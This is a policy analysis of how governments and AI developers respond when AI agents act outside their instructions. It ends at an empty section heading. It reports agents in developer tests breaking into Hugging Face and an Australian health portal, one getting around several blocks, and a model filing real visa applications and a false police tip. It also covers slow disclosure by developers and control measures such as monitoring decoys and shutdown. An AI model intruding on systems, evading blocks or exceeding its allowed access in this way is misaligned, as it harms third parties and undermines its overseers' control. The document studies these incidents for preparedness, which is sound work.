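Plans for a cyberattack on a bank assume that somebody is attacking. In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in its own tests broke into two outside systems, although nobody had told them to. Neither break-in was a crisis, because the organisations affected could repair the damage themselves. But both left detailed records of who knew what, which suggest where an existing plan would fail in a larger incident.

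### Who knew what, and when

Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had a warning more than six weeks earlier. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May, models whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing had reached the open internet, and that an internal team noticed.

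Hugging Face published its first account of the attack on 15 July. According to Antena 3's Romanian summary of *Politico*'s reporting, it was unclear which models had carried out the attack, or whether a person had directed them, until OpenAI came forward the following week. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, counts ten days from the weekend of the attack to OpenAI's message to Hugging Face. OpenAI conceded in August that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

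The other break-in happened first but took much longer to become public. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held no personal records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that OpenAI found the case during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. In November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges by date.

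| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
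| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day before the email because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

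Australian security staff missed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health portal, and Prime Minister Albanese ordered an inquiry into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told them. It said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

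The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had written to a public tip inbox, which staff checked once a day and which also received hoaxes. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, which was fair in terms of the data. The National Office of Cyber Security, which coordinates the response to cyber incidents under Australia's national plan, did not hear about it until 19 September. That afternoon, someone from the minister's office suggested also briefing the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

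Other companies were no quicker to detect or confirm incidents involving their models. A founder of the security firm Mitiga points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

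### How far the comparison with hacks and pandemics goes

In both incidents the developer held the best evidence. Services Australia's logs could show what had reached its server, but not what the agent was trying to do. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI's briefing. Health ministries have a similar problem when an outbreak starts in a country whose government is unwilling to discuss it.

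Investigators of an AI incident could in principle learn more from the developer's records than they would in an ordinary cyberattack, where the intruder's own records are out of reach. But the company that hands over the records may also be a suspect. The Australian inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and Services Australia was right to check OpenAI's account against its own logs. The developer's evidence is also easy to lose. Participants in a May 2026 workshop at the standards institute NIST warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident afterwards, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). A joint plan therefore has to get the company to preserve its records on the first day.

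Cyber planners mostly think about what an attacker might hit. Nelson (2026) explains in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the working definition NIST shares with a playbook from the US cybersecurity agency CISA fits cases where the AI is the victim or target. In the Hugging Face and Australian incidents, the AI was the source. Software has escaped its maker's control before. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental worm disabled a good part of the early internet, but it could only repeat itself, whereas the agent in Australia met several blocks and found a way around them. A disease can also adapt, but it has no operator who can switch it off. When an AI agent is the source, the fastest remedy is often for the developer to stop it and look for others like it. Disconnecting one infected machine, the standard first step in a cyber response, may not contain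 an agent that can use several connected services.

Identifying the culprit is slow in most cyberattacks, and AI adds the possibility that nobody intended the attack. In the days between Hugging Face's first account and OpenAI's admission, a government could not have ruled out a hostile state. If the target had been a power grid, the defence department might have prepared to retaliate for a company's failed test. Pandemic planners largely avoid this problem because doctors treat patients the same way whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory. Governments can also carry out much of the response to an AI incident without knowing its cause, but they need to know it before they make arrests, impose sanctions or take military action.

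The agents took 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, which is more than 140 an hour even if they worked for five full days. They did much of the work inside Hugging Face within 13 hours. No committee could approve each countermeasure at that pace. Speed alone isn't new, since the Slammer worm infected most of the world's vulnerable servers in about ten minutes in 2003. In 2026, people caused delays of ten days and 83 days, which would have given any committee time to meet if someone had alerted it. Earlier notice would have helped more in these two cases than faster meetings. When there are only a few hours to respond, the plan would have to let a named official ask for an agent to be cut off and explain the decision afterwards.

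After the July attack, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, which it could do because it held the weights. It could not do that to a stolen copy running abroad, and Wasil and colleagues point out that a government might have to negotiate with everyone who has the weights. A pandemic is the closer comparison, and health ministries at least have a treaty that obliges them to report serious outbreaks to the World Health Organization. The largest AI models need scarce and expensive chips, so investigators would have fewer places to search than for a virus. Borders matter even when no copy escapes, as Australian officials found when they had to schedule a call with a team in San Francisco to learn what had happened on their own server.

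### The October 2026 guidance

NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for control incidents on 16 October. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. Both break-ins seem to qualify, although the Australian one did little harm. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The event OpenAI's team saw on 26 May was at least a near-miss and arguably already an incident.

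The agencies group their ten practices into five stages. Most of the examples in the right-hand column come from the National Law Review's summary.

| Stage | Practices | What a developer would do, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisation | Give each agent only the access it needs, run drills, and start a test only when senior leaders accept the risk |
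| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checking the monitors | Plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent strays, and keep logs where agents cannot alter them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Save the model and time-stamped logs, stop the agents involved and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
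| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Send victims a timeline and transcripts, and notify the authorities |

Under the ninth practice, the agencies want companies first to meet any legal duties, including reporting to CISA and the police. They then invite companies to share control incidents and near-misses with AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without authority and why, whereas an ordinary cyber report may cover only which system was compromised. Knowing why the agent acted helps planners judge whether the same thing could happen at another company.

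The eighth practice might have made the most difference in Australia. If the first email had included a timeline and transcripts, Services Australia could have known from the start much of what it learned twelve days later. Mitiga's founder complains that the document leaves out the victims. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. He says about half reached an outside party, and that none of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time. His firm sells security services, so he has an interest in the subject, but he is right about the omission. A ministry can follow ordinary cyber guidance to repair its server, but it also needs to know whom to call at the developer and whom to alert in the rest of government.

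Companies have good reason to disclose less than the agencies ask. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is information a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review already advise companies to run some investigations under a lawyer's direction, so that legal privilege protects the findings. A government that wants candour probably has to promise something in return, as Australia did when it barred regulators from using information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents.

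### What companies must report by law

Company lawyers pay more attention to binding duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

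The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare delay, but it could have shortened the next 29, which was almost twice as long as California allows. But the California law probably wouldn't have applied, because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires serious harm, for example to health, infrastructure or property. Neither law would have required a report to the Australian government. Binding reporting duties mostly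 cover events far worse than those of 2026, so companies can choose whether to report the smaller events that could warn planners in time.

The US federal government was still preparing its incident-reporting rules in late 2026. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, and the White House's new AI task force was designing its own reporting process.

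### Which gaps from 2024 remain

Two years before these incidents, Wasil and colleagues had divided emergency preparedness into detecting a threat, escalating the news to the right people and responding in time. They found gaps in the US government's arrangements for all three.

On detection, Wasil and colleagues noted that Joe Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report the results of safety tests, but not worrying discoveries made in other ways. The gap in the law widened when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The October guidance partly replaces the order with a voluntary reporting channel that also covers near-misses. They had wanted more, including resident inspectors like those at nuclear power stations and regular government interviews with company staff. The guidance recommends independent auditors, but as partners of the company.

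They worried that a junior official might receive a credible warning and not know whom to tell, or that a senior official might not see why it mattered. They proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. They were writing about Washington, but their description fits the Australian inbox well. NIST and the NSA have now named centres to receive reports, so companies know where to write, but this doesn't establish who should alert a minister.

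They recommended response plans for particular scenarios, with triggers, contact lists and regular drills. CISA has since held tabletop exercises with AI companies and tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents (*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). This closes part of the gap, but Nelson's point about definitions applies, because the playbook mainly covers attacks on AI systems and is poorly suited to incidents in which an AI agent attacks somebody else.

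The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that the government act earlier, when someone discovers that a model has a dangerous capability but before anyone has used it. It distinguishes "finders", such as company staff and outside testers, from "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the threat. A coordinator in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would act as the link between them.

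If a developer reported that its new model could break into simulated computer systems, the coordinator would pass the report to CISA. CISA would check it, then arrange for the operators of essential services to use the same model to find and patch their own flaws. Other agencies would lead on other risks, such as the Energy Department on nuclear weapons. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, would handle anything that fitted no category, and a threat of hundreds or thousands of deaths would go to the president and the National Security Council. The coordinator would cost about $8 million a year at first, to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

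The Federation of American Scientists wanted Congress to require developers of advanced models to submit such reports, and warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting rules in Biden's order. Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse, now does a related job for software flaws rather than the abilities of AI models. A law could compel companies to report, but it would be harder to ensure that the people who see a warning sign recognise it. OpenAI's team saw its models on the internet 44 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A duty to report would have helped only if someone had thought the sighting worth reporting.

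### An annex or a separate plan?

Officials who agree on all these gaps may still disagree about where to put the remedies. One option is to add an AI annex to each existing plan for cyberattacks, blackouts or bank failures. The White House preferred this option in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for bringing AI incidents into "existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). NIST presented the October guidance as progress towards that goal, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

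The case for adding annexes to existing plans is that officials who don't yet know the cause will open the plan for the damage they can see, and a separate AI plan would give them one more thing to argue about. They have also rehearsed the existing plans and know which laws and budgets go with them. A specialised plan can be designed for the wrong scenario, as Britain's influenza strategy was before COVID-19. A plan written for stolen weights would be little help against an agent that its own developer is running. The Medicare incident partly supports this view. Once Services Australia had confirmed the flaw, its staff followed ordinary cyber procedure and took the portal offline the same day. But they were slow to tell the rest of government, and a one-page annex with the right telephone numbers might have prevented that delay.

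The case for a separate plan is that ordinary procedure may lead officials to ask the wrong questions. When the minister's office asked about the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia's security chief replied that the effort so far had gone into getting the incident "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective". From that perspective, the incident was minor because the security hole had been closed and no records had been stolen. That gives officials little reason to ask whether the developer's agents had been elsewhere in government. The agents had visited the websites of at least three other Australian public bodies, though ministers later described those visits as normal.

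NIST's report on its May workshop supports the case for separate AI plans more than the White House's position would suggest. MeriTalk quotes its warning that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. This argument is stronger for more extreme scenarios. If a developer were losing control of a model that was rapidly improving itself, Wasil and colleagues would want the government to halt its development, secure the weights and assemble AI and security experts within 48 hours. A plan for blackouts contains none of those steps, and it isn't clear who could order the development to halt.

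In practice the two camps overlap. Wasil and colleagues want plans for specific AI scenarios, but suggest adding AI to the existing National Preparedness System as a first step. NIST intends to revise its general incident guidance and has published a separate document for AI agents.

Annexes are the better place to plan for effects, because a hospital without power needs the same generators whatever caused the blackout. The source of the crisis needs its own short plan, setting out who calls the developer, what evidence the developer should keep, who may tell it to stop and which foreign governments to inform. That plan also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on visible damage, such as a developer's report of a serious control incident, since there was hardly any visible damage in the Medicare case. The annexes and the plan would have to name the same person to settle conflicts between them,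 for instance when the energy department wants an agent cut off at once and investigators want to watch it for another hour.

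## Who would run the response in the United States?

Neither of the AI directives that Donald Trump issued in June 2026 names an official to decide between departments that disagree about how to respond. If the US Energy Department wanted to cut an AI agent off from the power grid at once and the FBI wanted to watch it for another hour, they would have to rely on older rules for disasters and cyberattacks, under which such a dispute goes up through the National Security Council's committees to the president.

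### The older rules and their status

The National Response Framework is the federal government's general guide to responding to disasters. It replaced the plan that failed in Hurricane Katrina, and its fourth edition dates from 2019. The framework applies at all times, so departments can use it without anyone first declaring an "incident of national significance". It divides the work into 15 support functions, such as medical care and communications, each with a coordinating department. If an AI system caused a blackout, the Energy Department would coordinate federal help with restoring power, whatever had gone wrong with the software.

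Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016 to settle which agency does what after a cyberattack, and officials added the details that December in the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The directive covers any event on or through a computer network that endangers computers, their data or the infrastructure they control. An incident counts as "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to, for example, national security, the economy or public health.

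It is not entirely clear whether these documents are still current in late 2026. CISA released a draft of a new cyber plan for comment in December 2024, and in March 2025 Trump ordered a review of national preparedness and response policies. His two AI directives of June 2026 revoke neither PPD-41 nor the framework. But a president can replace a national security directive without publishing the change, so officials writing an AI plan should first confirm with the NSC staff which editions apply.

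Parts of PPD-41 are out of date. In it, Obama gave some of the response work to a cyber centre that CISA has since absorbed. He also made the White House cybersecurity coordinator chair of the main policy group, but Trump's first administration abolished the coordinator post in 2018.

### Four lines of effort

PPD-41 divides the response to a cyber incident into four lines of effort.

| Line of effort | Who leads | If someone stole an AI model |
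|---|---|---|
| Threat response | The Justice Department, through the FBI | Collect evidence, find the thief and look for ways to stop him |
| Asset response | Homeland Security, now through CISA | Help the company close the hole, and warn others at risk |
| Intelligence support | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Combine what the agencies know about the state that may be responsible |
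| The victim's own response | The affected department or company | Keep operating, and inform customers and regulators |

For a significant incident, the lead agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The NSC's committees can order this, or two or more departments can ask for it. The group also includes the department that oversees the affected sector, such as the Treasury for banks. The government formed one in December 2020, after Russian intelligence broke into federal departments through software from the company SolarWinds. In March 2021 the government invited private companies to join one for the first time, to help respond to attacks on Microsoft's email servers. An AI developer could join in the same way, though its engineers might say little if the FBI were also investigating their employer.

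The group coordinates the response, but each department keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the department heads agree otherwise. Policy disputes go to the Cyber Response Group, an NSC body that includes State, Treasury, Defense, Commerce and Energy, and from there to the deputies, the principals and the president.

The trigger is an incident's rating on the scale from white to black, which officials number from 0 to 5. An incident rated 3 (orange) or above counts as significant. Because the ratings depend mainly on likely harm, officials can rate an incident before they know who caused it, which is useful when the cause may be an AI agent. But an incident that does little visible harm stays at the bottom of the scale. If an agent had broken into an American health portal as OpenAI's did in Australia, the rating would probably have been too low for anyone to form a group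 and ask where else the agent had been.

### Which AI-enabled crises the cyber rules cover

An attack that people carry out with AI fits PPD-41 completely. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that by December 2026 CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents in which intruders used AI agents to automate attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The tools included Artex and Cairn, which belong to a class of software for testing an organisation's defences. CISA would not say how many federal agencies the intruders had breached. Otto (2026) reported in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that the FBI had meanwhile begun a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves against the same kind of tool. The two agencies' roles roughly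 matched the division of labour that PPD-41 set out in 2016.

A break-in by an agent acting without instructions also fits the definition in PPD-41, which does not require a hostile attacker or any intent. The assigned roles suit this case less well, because the FBI would be investigating the company that holds the evidence, CISA would be helping the victim, and neither would be specifically responsible for getting the developer to stop its other agents. It is doubtful whether the rules apply if the agent does not break into anything, for instance if it makes unauthorised payments using access that a bank gave it.

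The theft of a model counts as a theft of data, but much of the cyber plan is about repairing the victim's network, which doesn't recover a copy running abroad. If grid software misreads demand and causes a blackout, officials could argue over whether that is a cyber incident, but the National Response Framework covers the blackout either way. Neither the cyber plan nor the framework is meant for two navies whose software is pushing them towards a fight. The president, the NSC and the military chain of command would handle that.

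### What the June 2026 directives assign

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Three days later he signed a companion memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The order is mostly about cyber defence before an attack. Among other things, it directs several agencies to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework under which developers show the government their strongest models before release. The memorandum covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other departments with national security work.

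| Body | Executive order of 2 June | NSPM-11 of 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Sets up the clearinghouse for software flaws; helps design the test and the framework | Contributes to a joint strategy on AI risk |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models"; helps design the test and the framework | Builds security partnerships with AI companies; helps write the joint strategy |
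| CISA | Issues binding security directives to civilian departments; helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools; helps design the test and the framework | No task in its own name; its parent, Homeland Security, contributes to the joint strategy |
| Commerce | Gives advice on the test and the framework, through NIST | No task |
| Energy | No task | Applies AI to national security missions; helps build the partnerships with companies |
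| Defense | Secures its own systems | Revises its rules on autonomous weapons; speeds up its purchases of AI models; helps write the joint strategy |
| State | No task | Writes a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI |
| NSC staff | No task, though the national security adviser gives advice on CISA's directives | No task, though the adviser reviews the joint strategy before publication |

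The word "incident" does not appear in the order. The closest thing to a warning system is the voluntary framework, under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House specified that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Officials had until 1 August to design the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that they were still reviewing a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August, and that the White House had no plans to publish the result. A state governor or a foreign government therefore can't easily tell how much warning Washington would get about a dangerous model.

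NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but the term doesn't appear again in the public text, and nobody is assigned the work. Trump ordered a classified annex by early September, which may fill the gap. The definition covers recovery from degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, whether caused by malfunction or attack. That would suit a military model that an enemy had tampered with, but it poorly describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were working well.

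Another clause in NSPM-11 could affect the first hour of a crisis. It requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. A supplier should not be able to switch off such a system in the middle of a war. But if the system began acting outside its instructions, the developer would need approval before using the fastest remedy, shutting it down, and the public text does not name the official to contact.

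### The missing diplomats and the sidelined council

The executive order leaves out the State Department. That is easy to defend if the subject is American computers, but harder since the summer of 2026, when an American company's agent got into an Australian government system. In a worse case of that kind, a foreign government would want to know whether Washington had been behind the intrusion, and American diplomats would have to answer. NSPM-11 gives them only one task, which concerns threats to the United States from foreign AI. PPD-41 serves them better because it includes the State Department in the Cyber Response Group from the start.

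Horizon, which places technical experts in government, wrote in June that the order gives the NSC no role, though the adviser is consulted once. According to Horizon, the council's cyber staff do not seem to have been central to drafting the order. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly did much of that work, with a few dozen people. By law, that office also coordinates the development of the government's integrated response to major cyberattacks, so it could plausibly be responsible for an AI plan, despite its small size. In June Marco Rubio was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. This gave the State Department more influence than the texts suggest, but it also meant that disputes between State and another department would go to the official who ran State.

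Formal assignments can also be a poor guide to who acts. NSPM-11 gives Commerce no task, and neither directive mentions the department's export-control office. But within weeks Commerce had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular AI model, a stronger measure than any in either directive. NIST's AI centre kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers, while some evaluation work seemed to be moving to the NSA. OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should do that work. In an emergency, the NSA would have the advantage of more technical staff and the ability to handle secrets, but developers may speak more freely to an agency that does not collect intelligence.

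### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) on social media on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, relying on reports of the charter, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

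The leaders held their first official meeting on 15 October and adopted the charter, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the leaders divided the work.

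- Michael heads a committee on reporting and response. He is to develop a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).
- Kupor heads a committee on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson heads a committee on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September.

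Sacks is to lead a study of AI risks by the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to Stan, attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, although Hindustan Times reports that the Force's charter includes examining whether companies should be legally required to report breaches.

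CISA is not among the leaders, and Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted the day after the announcement that the agency had no visible role in the project. If that continues, Michael will be designing a reporting system without the agency that answers most calls for help. Companies would also have another place to report incidents. A developer whose agent broke into a power company could already report to the FBI, to CISA and, under the October guidance on control incidents, to centres at NIST and the NSA.

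### The first case: twenty visa applications

The Force acted before it had adopted a charter. On Thursday 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report based on Axios. The department had processed none of the applications, and the model had not broken into any of the department's systems.

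Anthropic was testing models on tasks that involve real and simulated websites. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) explains that in one case, a model could not get a practice copy of a government form to work, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic described this case without naming the agency. It found most of these cases by searching old transcripts in a review that began in July. It told the Philadelphia police about the false tip they had received nine days after discovering it.

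The task force's leaders responded the day after Anthropic's message. They demanded that AI companies disclose such incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm, and said the process "is not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as the task force's first "action". But the leaders named no penalty or means of enforcement, and most of the administration's approach still relied on voluntary promises.

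The visa case did not need a joint response, because consular officials could discard the forms. It does suggest that the Force can put public pressure on a company within a day. Such pressure can work on American developers, who want government contracts and goodwill. It would have less effect on a criminal group, or on a company that had decided to follow its lawyers' advice to stay silent.

### The Justice Department's task force

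Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force inside the Justice Department in a memorandum dated 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. The task force is the department's main point of contact with the Force. It also organises criminal and civil cases involving AI, sorts out overlapping investigations and recommends priorities, according to the National Law Review. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, Blanche's two deputies on the matter, lead it, and the FBI and several legal divisions each send a representative.

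If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it when they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. The National Law Review warns that such steps tend to slow investigations, but ExecutiveGov notes that prosecutors may skip them in urgent cases, such as an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence. Because of that exception, the arrangement should do little harm in a crisis and may do some good. If an AI agent attacked companies in six states, the task force could keep six teams of prosecutors from sending the developer six different demands for the same logs. But it would be coordinating only lawyers, and other departments would have no reason to follow its lead.

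### Who can give an order?

A body can direct a response if it can give orders to another department's staff, spend money on the response or settle disputes between departments. The published accounts don't describe the Force as having any of these powers. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump's announcement did not indicate what authority the Force would have, and Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any enforcement. CNA reports that the White House established the Force for 120 days, so it may not exist when the next crisis comes.

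Its leaders do have powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate a company and sue it, and Clayton heads the intelligence agencies. But under PPD-41, Clayton's office leads only the intelligence line of effort. He could not order the FBI to make an arrest or CISA to warn the banks. In the power grid case, he could tell the Energy Department what the agent seemed to be doing, but someone else would have to settle the department's disagreement with the FBI.

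The chair's access to the president may matter more than any of this. Clayton can ask Trump or Wiles for a quick decision, and a decision from the president binds every department. But the JIATF-South drug task force could direct other agencies' ships quickly only because those agencies had agreed beforehand. The Force has not announced a comparable agreement with the departments.

### The argument over the Force

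Trump argues that the government needs the Force to coordinate its work on AI but does not need new restrictions, because it can use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for wrongdoing. He wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects rules to develop through dialogue, much as financial regulators worked out risk models with the industry.

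The administration has a fair point about existing powers when it comes to crisis planning, because the FBI, CISA and the Energy Department already have most of the responsibilities they would need, and a president can get them working together far faster than Congress can pass a law. But the comparison with finance supports the critics. American bank supervisors can examine a bank's books and punish it for hiding losses, which is a large part of why banks talk to them so openly. Nobody in the Force has yet claimed a similar right to inspect an AI developer.

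Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said that nobody knew what authority the role carried, or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. All three are Democrats. Their party won majorities in the November elections, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that this will lead to investigations of the AI companies.

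These critics mostly want enforceable safeguards, which would make some crises less likely but would not settle who runs the response to one. Only Warner's question about authority bears directly on a joint plan. Trahan's point about durability is also serious, because Clinton's directive on joint planning fell out of use as soon as he left office.

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security proposed an alternative, with an interagency working group and contingency plans for AI scenarios. The Force resembles the working group but has more senior members and a stronger interest in promoting the industry. The bigger difference is in contingency planning. The Force's known tasks are a risk study, a reporting system and recommendations to the president, none of which requires departments to agree in advance on what they would do in a crisis.

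A working group could fail in the same way if its members wrote vague plans or the departments ignored them. But planning for a specific scenario makes the disagreement hard to avoid. Officials who had to write a plan for an AI agent loose in the power grid would soon discover that the Energy Department and the FBI wanted different things, and they could ask the president to choose before a crisis happened.

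## What have other governments and international bodies arranged?

In October 2026 British ministers took up the question of how departments should respond when an AI agent gets out of control, which the Super Intelligence Force had not addressed. Over the next two months they announced several programmes and a new cabinet committee, without saying who would lead such a response. Australia, the European Union and China had each settled other parts of the problem.

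### The United Kingdom's October measures

The British government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 21 July and announced an AI taskforce under the prime minister three days later, according to TechRadar's *When software is no longer the bottleneck, every industry changes*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now sits in the cabinet.

On 12 October Narayan divided the new work among several ministers and agencies, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). He would lead the use of AI to find weaknesses in government systems with Dan Jarvis, the security minister, and the cyber minister, who belongs to the culture department. Jarvis would also run a wider programme against cyberattacks. The culture department, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for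 the government, would work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) justifies that last task on the grounds that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments are designed for.

Only some of these measures were in operation by early December.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
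|---|---|
| Using AI to find flaws in government systems | Two pilots have helped find and fix over 1,000 potential flaws, and the government is extending them |
| Testing the latest AI models | Under way at the AI Security Institute |
| Procedures for incidents involving AI agents | In preparation |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Announced on 30 November |
| Reports within 24 hours of serious cyberattacks on essential services | In a bill that Parliament has not passed |
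| Reports of serious AI incidents and near misses | Under consideration |
| Applying the bill's rules to government services | The government promises an amendment committing it to a review |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December |

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data policy, criticised the October package for containing no new power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026). Her institute had argued in July that the AI Security Institute had excellent technical staff but depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they caused harm (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026).

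In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled the first four factory inspectors, whose posts Parliament created in 1833 because earlier factory laws had achieved little. His example helps his critics, because those inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's consent. But a British power to inspect would not remove every obstacle to testing. The Trump administration had for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest models, and an American company facing contradictory orders from the British and American governments would probably obey the American one.

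### The Work and Pensions attack and the AI Cabinet Committee

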